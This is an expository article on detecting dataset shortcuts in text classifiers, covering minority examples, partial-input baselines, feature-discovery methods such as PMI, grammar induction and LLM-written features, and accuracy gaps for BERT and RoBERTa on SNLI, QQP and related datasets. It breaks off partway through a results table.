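# Testing whether text classifiers rely on dataset shortcuts: minority examples and contrast examples

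## Shortcuts, minority examples and what it means for a classifier to rely on a shortcut

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or an online comment "toxic" or "non-toxic". Most classifiers learn to do this from a dataset of texts that people have labelled. A dataset shortcut is a simple feature of those texts that predicts the label but isn't what the task is about. A classifier that learns the shortcut can score well on test examples from the same dataset but fail on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

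Many of the best-known cases come from natural language inference (NLI). The task supplies two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the label "neutral"). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this pair:

- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

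The correct label is entailment. A classifier could reach it by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the judge and the actor trade places in the premise, the two methods give different answers, because the premise still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it.

The word-matching method works well on ordinary data. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that in SNLI, a large NLI dataset, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist wholly of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. Because the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed about 96% of the time. This is probably because the people who wrote the hypotheses seem to have produced many entailments by deleting words from the premise.

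Crossing the feature with the label gives four kinds of example:

| | Label is entailment | Label is neutral or contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Every hypothesis word occurs in the premise | Supporting example | Minority example |
| Some hypothesis word is new | Entailment without the feature | Other label without the feature |

Entailment is the majority label here, meaning the most common label among training examples that have the shortcut feature. An example with the feature is a supporting example if it has the majority label and a minority example if it has a different one. The term "minority examples" comes from *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) call them "counter-examples" in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, and other papers use "anti-biased examples".

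Minority examples are scarce, and their number depends on the exact definition of the feature. In MNLI, another large NLI dataset, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports 727 contradicting examples, presumably because it implemented the feature differently.

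Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a different MNLI shortcut, in which negation words such as "never" predict contradiction. They split the data into six groups, one for each combination of label and negation (present or absent), and reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. But a classifier that expects contradictions to contain negation can also go wrong on contradictions without it, which belong in the bottom row of the table because the feature is absent.

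### The datasets and the classifiers

Much of the research uses the same few datasets.

- SNLI has about 570,000 NLI pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.
- MNLI, also called MultiNLI, has more than 425,000 pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the same way, but the premises come from more varied sources, including fiction, letters and telephone speech.
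- QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to say whether the two questions are paraphrases. Its main shortcut is again word overlap.
- IMDb is a set of paragraph-length film reviews with the labels positive and negative. Some reviewers state a score in the text, and Friedman and colleagues found that phrases such as "4/10" carried the negative label 96.8% of the time.
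- CivilComments draws on 1.8 million comments that a commenting platform made public when it closed in 2017. As *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes, at least ten annotators rated the toxicity of each comment. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, also marks whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. According to Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, such mentions go together with the toxic label, so harmless comments that mention an identity are the minority examples.

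Two further collections, HANS and PAWS, are challenge sets, which researchers built so that a known shortcut fails. HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, contains 30,000 NLI pairs generated from templates. In half of them, the overlap shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". PAWS does the same for paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noted that only about 1,000 QQP pairs contain exactly the same words, and just 20% of those are not paraphrases. They therefore made 108,463 new pairs with high word overlap and had people judge them. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" differ only in word order but are not paraphrases.

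The classifiers in most of these studies are versions of BERT or RoBERTa. BERT is a Transformer neural network that first learns general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text, a stage called pre-training. Researchers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the labelled examples of one task. RoBERTa is a later model with the same design and more pre-training data.

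### Three claims about a shortcut

Papers on shortcuts make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is only about the dataset, where a feature predicts the label although the task is about something else. The second is that a classifier does well on supporting examples and badly on minority examples, so its errors line up with the shortcut. The third and most demanding claim is that the classifier relies on the shortcut in the strict sense, meaning that changing the feature while holding the rest of the relevant content fixed changes the prediction.

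The partial-input baseline has caused much confusion between them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The researcher keeps one part of the input, deletes the rest from the training and test sets, trains a model from scratch on what remains, and tests it. For NLI, the usual choice is to keep the hypothesis and drop the premise. Nobody can tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without seeing the premise, so the model should do no better than guessing, which on SNLI is right about a third of the time.

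Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI using the hypothesis alone, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. They tried ten NLI datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. Gururangan and colleagues got 67% on SNLI with a simple model of single words and word pairs, and traced part of the result to the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. For instance, "sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a caption, so workers often used it when they needed a contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in hypotheses written by language models.

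These results show that SNLI contains shortcuts, but not whether a classifier that sees both sentences relies on them, because the hypothesis-only model is a different model that could learn only from the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare it to a person who has to learn a task without the relevant context. That person has to rely on shortcuts, but might well learn to do the task properly if given all the material.

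Their own figures for RoBERTa on SNLI are 70% from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. A model that ignored the premise throughout would hardly reach 91%, so the full model must be getting something from it. On the examples that both models answer correctly, however, the accuracies leave open whether the full model compared the two sentences or took the giveaway. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems about right. (Whether full-input models do in fact ignore the premise takes a different kind of experiment.)

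A poor score from a partial-input baseline proves even less. Feng and colleagues made an artificial version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once per label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess on this dataset, while a model that sees both sentences can label every example correctly without any inference. Feng and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI. Adding only the premise's last noun raised a hypothesis-only BERT's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, though the noun looks useless to a human reader.

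Testing the claim about errors requires a classifier that sees the whole input. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only model got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. The best of three full-input models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on the giveaways, but the scores are evidence only for a weaker claim, that errors are more common where the hypothesis-only model fails. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is far above chance on examples where the hypothesis-only model scores zero by construction. McCoy and colleagues described their finding on HANS more carefully, as behaviour "consistent with" the use of the shortcut.

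To show that a classifier depends on a shortcut, a researcher has to change the input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that models can differ widely in how much they depend on a shortcut present in the same benchmark. Xu and Gao studied benchmarks in which a language model has to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. In 310 of 311 runs from one agent system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so the rule "pick the last step with reasoning" was right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, so that the rule picked a later step while the error stayed where it was. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, neither fine-tuned on the benchmark, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points of accuracy. Four models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 points.

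The fine-tuned models also showed that a prediction can depend on a shortcut without matching the answer the shortcut gives. At most 8.4% of the answers that had matched the old stopping point moved to the new one. The answers that became wrong were all steps after the error, but most were not the new stopping point. A test that counted only answers at the new stopping point would have missed most of the dependence.

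### Which correlations count as shortcuts

All of this assumes that someone can say which features are "not what the task is about". That is easy enough for word overlap in NLI, but researchers disagree about whether the word "amazing" in a film review is such a feature.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict view in *Competency Problems* that no single word should carry any information about the label in a task that tests language understanding. They therefore count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in positive reviews, but a competent reader would never judge a review by that word alone, because meaning depends on how words combine and "amazing" may be negated or sarcastic. A classifier that learns this correlation is picking up reviewers' habits, which may differ in the next collection of texts.

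They support this with a simple model of how the correlations get into a dataset. Suppose there are two labels and, in an unbiased world, a word appears equally often with each. When an example containing the word has the negative label, the person collecting the data discards it with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share with the positive label is 1/(2 − *r*). That is one half when *r* is zero, two thirds when *r* is one half, and 1 when the collector discards every such example. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the correlation and only makes it easier to detect.

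Small skews may matter as well as large ones. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to a label with the 50 with the weakest. The model's average probability for that label differed by 8 to 15 percentage points between the two groups. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the test may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

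The view is attractive in practice because it replaces a judgement about each word with a count. Its proponents acknowledge a limit, however. Using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately, but it becomes a distraction when the goal is to test understanding.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that nearly everything fails the criterion. Eisenstein distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, two questions that the strict view merges. For example, if reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is therefore spurious in the causal sense. It is also more likely to fail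 in other data, since a group of reviewers who dislike pizza is much easier to imagine than one that uses "amazing" as an insult.

The reply also argues that correlations of the "amazing" kind arise even when nobody is biased. Eisenstein considers sentences made of a subject, a verb that may be negated ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective. Suppose nine in ten reviewers state their opinion without negation, whether they liked the food or not. Favourable adjectives then appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the label, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious", and balance their negative reviews in the same way. Each addition to the grammar brings more such conditions, so real text will almost never meet them. Even in the perfectly balanced case, changing the verb or the adjective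 would reverse the sentiment. Counting therefore cannot separate harmful correlations from harmless ones. That requires knowledge of the task, such as knowing that the actors' names should not affect whether a review is positive.

Eisenstein's argument about which correlations to worry about seems stronger. Counting is still useful, because a feature must predict the label to be a shortcut, and counts can supply candidates for a person to judge. But Eisenstein concedes that the causal criterion also has a difficult case, negation in NLI. Negation is one of the shortcuts that started this line of research, yet adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that neither criterion fits features like this, and that they are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones.

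The difference affects how one tests for reliance. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something irrelevant to the label and check that the prediction stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest edit that changes the correct label and check that the prediction changes too. An invariance test suits a name or a mention of pizza. With negation, a changed prediction may be correct, so the researcher has to work out the correct label of each edited text before interpreting the result.

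## Finding candidate shortcuts in dataset statistics

McCoy and colleagues knew which shortcut they were looking for when they built HANS, but a researcher with a new dataset often doesn't. The researcher can instead search the labelled texts for features that predict the label, then have a person judge which of them are irrelevant to the task. The results depend mostly on what counts as a feature.

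### Counting words

The simplest features are single words. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words in NLI data by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a label's share among the examples that contain a word with its share overall:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

When the labels are equally common, as in SNLI, p(label) is constant and the ranking depends only on the share of the word's examples that have the label. Gardner and colleagues point out that a word that occurs once gets the top score for whichever label it came with, so researchers who use PMI also have to pick an arbitrary minimum count.

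Their replacement is a *z*-score, which takes the number of occurrences into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the expected share if the word were unrelated to the label (one third in SNLI). Suppose a word occurs once, in a contradiction. Its PMI for that label is 1.10, the maximum, but its *z*-score is only 1.4. A word that occurs 10,000 times, with 40% of those occurrences in contradictions, has a PMI of just 0.18 but a *z*-score of 14.

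Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. With that many tests, some words would look significant by chance, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which raised the threshold to a *z*-score of about 5. Words already known to give away the label, such as "nobody" and "sleeping", exceed this threshold, but so do many common words with only a slight skew. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

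A high score doesn't always indicate an artefact. Gardner and colleagues also scored verb-preposition pairs in a parsing dataset, where the task is to decide whether a phrase like "with forks" belongs to the verb or to the noun before it. "Have" with "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, but only because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in modern English, so they don't count it as an artefact. The result also depends on dataset size. Far fewer words passed in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI.

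The more serious limitation is that word counts don't capture how the parts of an input relate to each other. They can't be used to detect the overlap shortcut or a hypothesis that is unusually long for its premise. Similarly, "woman" in a hypothesis is weak evidence about the label unless we know that the subject of the premise is a man.

### Patterns from a grammar

Friedman and colleagues search for larger patterns by learning a grammar of the dataset and using pieces of the grammar as features. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting a symbol as other symbols or as words. Applying rules to a starting symbol until only words remain produces a sentence, and the steps form a tree. In a probabilistic grammar, every rule has a probability. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it, and the probability of a sentence is the sum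 of the probabilities of all the trees that produce it.

For pairs of sentences, they use a synchronous grammar, in which one tree produces both sentences. Each leaf holds a word from the premise and a word from the hypothesis, such as man/woman. Either side can be empty (ε), so ε/tall means the hypothesis adds "tall". The grammar can therefore represent substitutions, insertions and deletions.

The search for features then goes as follows.

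1. They fix the size of the grammar at 96 symbols. Of these, 64 produce words and 32 combine other symbols. None has a meaning at the start.
2. They adjust the rule probabilities to make the training texts as probable as possible. The labels play no part, and all classes share one grammar, so that a symbol has the same role in each. One symbol in the SNLI grammar always produces pairs of verbs, for example, but it is more likely to produce walk/walking in entailments and stand/sits in contradictions.
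3. They find the most likely tree for every training example.
4. They collect the complete subtrees, meaning a symbol together with everything below it down to the words. Each subtree becomes a yes/no feature, which is true of an example if its tree contains that subtree.
5. They rank the subtrees by their mutual information with the label.
6. They group high-ranking subtrees that have the same top symbol and the same majority label. The group counts as one feature, true if any of its members occurs.

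The researchers coined the group names, such as "subject antonym" for a group that includes man/woman, boy/girl and dog/cat.

They applied the method to IMDb, SNLI, QQP and SUBJ, a dataset of single sentences with the labels "subjective" and "objective". These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature | Typical patterns | Training examples | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Names, negative | steven seagal, uwe boll | 174 | Negative, 95.5% |
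| IMDb | Names, positive | james stewart, jon voight | 751 | Positive, 88.6% |
| IMDb | High ratings | 10/10, 8/10 | 486 | Positive, 98.8% |
| IMDb | Lengths of time | 30 minutes, 2 hours | 1,412 | Negative, 76.7% |
| SUBJ | Mentions of the film | the film, this movie | 980 | Subjective, 86.3% |
| SUBJ | Characters' lives | his wife, his father | 1,628 | Objective, 80.1% |
| SNLI | Subject antonym | man/woman, dog/cat | 1,235 | Contradiction, 91.1% |
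| SNLI | Verb antonym | standing/sitting | 695 | Contradiction, 92.6% |
| SNLI | Definite article | a/the, ε/the | 15,436 | Contradiction, 39.2% |
| SNLI | Added adjective | ε/tall, ε/sad | 1,945 | Neutral, 72.1% |
| SNLI | Added function word | ε/to, ε/for | 14,478 | Neutral, 50.5% |
| SNLI | Copied verb | walking/walking | 1,326 | Entailment, 68.4% |
| QQP | Discussion topics | new year/new year | 2,179 | Paraphrase, 82.9% |
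| QQP | Changed question word | why/how | 3,348 | Not a paraphrase, 70.8% |

Several of these show how people made the dataset. SNLI workers who needed a contradiction often swapped the subject or the verb for its opposite, and those who needed a neutral hypothesis added a detail. These added details probably also explain why "for" and "to" top the word counts for the neutral label, since both can introduce a purpose that an image caption doesn't mention. In QQP, pairs that share a popular discussion topic, such as New Year's resolutions or the 2016 US election, are mostly paraphrases.

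One QQP pattern is easy to misread as perfect copying. The grammar's vocabulary is limited to 20,000 words, and a single placeholder replaces every rarer word, so "What is instagramtop.com?" and "What is bestmytest.com?" become identical. In the 38 training pairs with this pattern, the two questions share a template but contain different rare words, and none of the pairs are paraphrases.

### Scoring a feature by mutual information

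Mutual information measures how much, on average, one learns about the label from knowing whether a feature is present:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [ p(y, z) / ( p(y) p(z) ) ]

*Z* is 1 if the example has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, *Y* is the label, and the sum is over every combination of their values. Friedman and colleagues add one to each count before estimating the probabilities so that none is zero. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

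The sum is easier to follow in two parts, one for the examples that have the feature and one for those that don't. Each part is the distance between the label shares in that group and the shares overall, weighted by the size of the group. Their SNLI training sample has about 65,000 pairs, with the three labels equally common. "Subject antonym" occurs in 1,235 of them, or 1.9%. Of these, 91.1% are contradictions, and splitting the rest evenly gives 4.45% for each of the other labels. The distance from one third each is

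0.911 × ln(0.911 / 0.333) + 2 × 0.0445 × ln(0.0445 / 0.333) ≈ 0.737 nats

Multiplying that by 1.9% gives 0.0140. Slightly less than one third of the remaining pairs are contradictions, which adds about 0.0003, for a total of roughly 0.014 nats.

"Definite article" covers 15,436 pairs, or 23.7%, but only 39.2% of them are contradictions, and each of the other two labels accounts for 30.4%. The distance is 0.0075 nats. Multiplying it by 23.7% gives 0.0018, and the remaining pairs add 0.0006, for a total of about 0.002. The antonym feature scores about six times as high, even though it covers less than a twelfth as many pairs.

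This measure does penalize rare features. A feature that occurred in ten pairs, all of them contradictions, would score less than 0.0002 and rank below the word "the", whereas PMI would put it at the top. Penalizing rarity suits a summary of the whole dataset, but a shortcut that determines the answer in only a few examples can rank far down the list.

The scores are also small in absolute terms. The label of an SNLI pair carries ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of information, and the presence or absence of a subject antonym supplies a little over 1% of that. The score is useful for ranking features, but a feature with a low score can still cause errors in the examples that contain it. BERT, for example, makes far more errors on pairs where a subject antonym points to the wrong label.

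### What the grammar adds, and where it stops

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the extra structure was worth adding by removing it. The full "subject antonym" feature requires the two words to be in matching positions. A simpler version requires only that one word of the pair occur anywhere in the premise and the other anywhere in the hypothesis. An even simpler version uses only the hypothesis.

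| Version of "subject antonym" | Training examples | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Words in matching positions | 1,235 | 91% |
| One word in each sentence | 3,299 | 66% |
| Word in the hypothesis only | 28,372 | 36% |

The hypothesis word alone is hardly better than chance, so a search limited to single words would have missed nearly all of the signal. In QQP, however, 83% of examples with the "discussion topics" feature are paraphrases when positions must match and 82% when they need not, which suggests that position matters little there and that pairs of phrases would be enough.

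The grammar's main practical limit is text length. The computation needed to parse a pair of sentences grows with the cube of the product of their lengths. Friedman and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose word counts multiply to less than 225, such as a 15-word sentence with a 14-word one. About 80% of SNLI pairs and 70% of QQP pairs fit this limit. Even then, training the grammar and parsing the data took 12 to 24 hours on four graphics processors. Single texts need less computation. For IMDb, Friedman and colleagues split the reviews into sentences to train the grammar but counted features over whole reviews.

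A synchronous grammar also assumes that one tree can describe both sentences. This works for image captions and short hypotheses, but less well when the two sentences have very different structures. Because each subtree represents a particular phrase, the method has no feature for quantities measured over the whole pair, such as the share of words in common or the ratio of the two lengths. Word overlap in QQP therefore appears only as a long list of matching words and phrases.

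### Features written by a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) allow almost any feature that a short piece of code can compute. A language model proposes each candidate as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example. One of these lines returns true if the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

They begin with 5,000 MNLI examples, balanced across the three labels. They remove the labels, show the examples to GPT-4o in batches of 40, and ask for up to five surface patterns per batch that recur in the examples but aren't necessary for the task. This produces 625 candidates, which they reduce in four stages.

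| Stage | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o proposes patterns | 625 |
| Remove duplicates and near-identical descriptions | 395 |
| Check and repair the code | 301 |
| Merge similar features that are true of mostly the same examples | 172 |
| Test the link with each label and select | 10 |

The repair stage runs each expression on the examples that prompted it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the results fit the description, and GPT-4o rewrites the expressions that fail.

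The statistical stage uses the labels for the first time. Ravuru and Srivastava set aside 30% of the examples and, on the other 70%, apply Fisher's exact test to all 516 combinations of 172 features and three labels. The test takes four counts (feature present or absent, label present or absent) and gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the feature and label were unrelated. To limit chance findings, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false discoveries to at most 5% of the accepted links on average. It is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false discovery.

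A feature must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high with the feature as without it. Features that pass these tests must pass them again on the held-out examples. Finally, they discard features that are too common or too weak as predictors, choose one from each cluster of features that tend to occur together, and keep the ten with the best combined score.

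Nine of the ten features fall into two groups. Three are versions of word overlap, which predict entailment, and six involve negation or absolute words such as "never" and "every", which predict contradiction. The tenth is the length rule, with an odds ratio of 3.26 for the neutral label. The highest-scoring feature combines a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Its odds ratio is 10.01, but it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, and it later failed the rewriting test on both BERT and RoBERTa.

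It also helps to read the code, because a feature may match more examples than its description implies. Ravuru and Srivastava describe one feature as an "existential" premise plus negation in the hypothesis, which suggests premises such as "There is a dog", but their code treats any premise containing "there", "was", "is" or "are" as existential.

They present the result as an independent rediscovery of known shortcuts. That seems somewhat generous, because the prompt lists word overlap and length ratios among the things an expression may compute, and GPT-4o has probably seen published work on the shortcuts in MNLI. The results show that the procedure can express these features and confirm them statistically, but they are weaker evidence that it would find a shortcut nobody had described. The choice of GPT-4o doesn't seem critical. When they repeated the discovery stage with an open-weight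 model, gpt-oss-120b, for about $3, it again produced overlap, negation and length features, though it missed two features that combine words from both sentences.

### Word counts and written features on CivilComments

CivilComments allows a better comparison between UNMASK and word counts, because its comments are annotated for eight identities that the features can be checked against. Neither method had access to those annotations. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, and none matched an identity. Six of the ten UNMASK features contained identity terms, and together they covered six of the eight identities (Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, white and LGBTQ), missing male and female.

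The count slightly overstates UNMASK's advantage over PMI, because a feature can contain a whole list of words. One of the ten features covers four identities by itself, so ten single words were unlikely to cover as many. A longer PMI list might also have included some identity terms. Still, PMI has a real weakness here. Insults predict toxicity very strongly because they make up much of it, and they crowd out weaker correlations that have less to do with the task. UNMASK is also affected, as one of its ten features is a list of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid".

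A yes/no expression cannot capture anything that takes judgement to recognise. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples, along with properties of the whole dataset, such as one label being more common than another. An empty search therefore does not show whether the data are clean. They ran the discovery stage on RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers from language models. In the safety section, it found apologetic refusals, which were associated with the preferred answer at an odds ratio of up to 161. In the section on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidates survived, and they acknowledge that this could mean either that there is no surface pattern or that their expressions cannot describe it.

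### Descriptions in plain language

A description in ordinary English can cover topic and style. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, gave GPT-3 five texts from each of two groups and had it complete a sentence beginning "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Five texts are a tiny sample, so they repeated this with different selections to collect 60 descriptions. They then used a second language model to check each description on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group, and ranked the descriptions by how well they told the groups apart.

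They tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class. In 41 of them (76%), at least one of the system's top five descriptions had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human description. A smaller GPT-3 model without extra training or the checking step reached 7%.

On SUBJ the system did better than the people. It described the "objective" class as plot summaries and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. The dataset's makers had collected the sentences from those two sources, though several later papers used SUBJ as a plain test of subjectivity. The grammar features show a similar split, with "the film" typical of one class and "his wife" of the other. The agreement between two quite different methods is fairly good evidence that a model could do well on SUBJ by recognising the kind of document.

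Zhong and colleagues also found a shortcut in a dataset of spam text messages, where the system reported that spam had more hyperlinks. They then ran a small test on a RoBERTa classifier that was 99% accurate on the dataset, using ten of their own work messages that contained links. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after they removed the links.

Descriptions are more flexible than code but less precise. A reader has to interpret a description, so it may not give the same answer every time, as a line of code does. The model that did the checking was often wrong, and it was less reliable than a simple rule even at spotting hyperlinks. People also disagree about what some descriptions mean, such as "offensive". And because a short sentence can convey only part of the difference between two groups, several descriptions may be equally good.

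### When real evidence ranks highest

The insults on CivilComments illustrate a problem with every method that ranks features by their link with the label. In sentiment data, the strongest predictors are words like "terrible" and "excellent", which most people would want a classifier to use. All ten features that Ravuru and Srivastava selected on IMDb were lists of such words, with odds ratios above 4. They later ran a rewriting test and found no reliance on any of the features they could check. Friedman and colleagues also found sentiment words at the top of their IMDb ranking. The ratings and actors' names stood out because the grammar had put them under separate symbols, where a person looking through the groups could notice them.

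Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, try to separate the two kinds automatically. They estimate each word's importance from the attention scores of a trained BERT classifier, which are the weights BERT uses to combine the words in a text. They then compare a word's importance in two collections of reviews, because a word like "great" should matter in any review, whereas "Spielberg" matters only in reviews of films.

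That comparison doesn't remove words like "delicious", which are real evidence but only about restaurants. So in a third step, they replace each remaining word with synonyms and measure the change in accuracy, which should be small if the classifier has learned what the word means.

To evaluate each step, they asked three annotators whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. If a word did not determine the sentiment, it counted as a true shortcut.

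| Share of the top 50 words that are shortcuts | Film reviews (SST-2) | Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | Kitchen products (Amazon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 2% | 18% | 78% |
| After comparing collections | 4% | 30% | 100% |
| After replacing with synonyms | 32% | 56% | 100% |

The kitchen list is mostly brand names and utensils. Another test used biographies with a known shortcut. Other researchers had altered them so that gender predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The method's top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words on those researchers' list.

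Both filters seem to help, but two thirds of the final words for film reviews were still ones that annotators considered real evidence. The synonym step can also mislead. In one published example, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned a negative prediction positive, but the new sentence included the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", which may have affected the prediction as much as the loss of "bread" did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores may not reflect how a model reaches its prediction. The method also works mainly with single words, so, like word counts, it misses shortcuts based on overlap and length.

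Comparing collections also requires that the shortcut be missing from at least one of them. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this is rarely true when both collections come from the same annotation procedure. For example, a habit shared by the workers who wrote SNLI and MNLI, such as using negation for contradictions, would look like real evidence because it appears in both collections.

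## Accuracy on examples that contradict a known shortcut

The easiest way to check whether a classifier's errors follow a candidate shortcut is to use examples already in the dataset. The researcher takes examples that have the shortcut feature and were not used in training, then sorts them by label into supporting examples, which fit the shortcut, and minority examples, which contradict it. The researcher then compares the classifier's accuracy on the two groups. Overall accuracy would hide the difference because supporting examples outnumber minority examples.

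*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) is an early example of this design. Its minority group for film reviews contained sentences with a name that usually appears in sentences of the opposite sentiment, such as a negative sentence with "spielberg" or a positive one with "seagal".

If the classifier ignores the feature and the two groups are otherwise alike, its accuracy should be about equal on both. Most problems with the test arise because the groups may differ in other ways.

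### Results on SNLI and QQP

Friedman and colleagues ran the comparison on 18 of the features their grammar found, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers they had fine-tuned on the same data. The table gives ten of the 18, with accuracies in per cent.

| Feature | Majority label | BERT, supporting | BERT, minority | RoBERTa, supporting | RoBERTa, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: verb antonym | Contradiction | 99.4 | 55.6 | 98.8 | 66.7 |
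| SNLI: subject antonym | Contradiction | 96.9 | 61.5 | 97.3 | 76.9 |
| SNLI: added adjective | Neutral | 94.4 | 69.2 | 94.2 | 74.1 |
| SNLI: copied verb | Entailment | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 | 83.6 |
| SNLI: definite article | Contradiction | 86.2 | 82.2 | 88.9 | 82.9 |
| QQP: discussion topics | Paraphrase | 98.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 | 66.7 |
| QQP: same question word | Paraphrase | 90.3 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 76.9 |
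| QQP: changed question word | Not a paraphrase | 87.4 | 81.2 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
| QQP: added word | Not a paraphrase | 86.8 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 85.5 |
| QQP: deleted word | Not a paraphrase | 85.4 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 |

BERT did better on the supporting examples for 17 of the 18 features. The exception was deletions in QQP, where one question has a word with no counterpart in the other. On these, BERT was slightly better on the minority examples, and RoBERTa did equally well on both groups. Deletions are very common and only weakly tied to the label (61.6% of the training pairs that have one are not paraphrases, against 50% by chance), so a classifier would gain little from relying on them.

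The gap is generally larger for features that predict the label more strongly, but not always. Pairs with the same question word are paraphrases only 60.3% of the time, yet BERT's gap is 15 points. Pairs with a changed question word have their majority label 70.8% of the time, and the gap is 6 points. This may be because two questions that start with "how" also tend to share other words, in which case word overlap could explain the 15-point gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the models may use every available feature to some extent, but the same pattern could arise if the models used a few features that overlap with the rest.

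They then repeated the test with the simpler versions of the features, which ignore word positions or the whole first sentence. Each cell in the table below gives BERT's accuracy on the supporting examples first.

| Version of the feature | Subject antonym | Verb antonym | Discussion topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | 96.9 / 61.5 | 99.4 / 55.6 | 98.4 / 56.9 |
| Anywhere in the two sentences | 95.5 / 81.1 | 97.8 / 68.2 | 98.3 / 58.1 |
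| Second sentence only | 88.2 / 84.2 | 93.1 / 82.6 | 98.2 / 68.3 |

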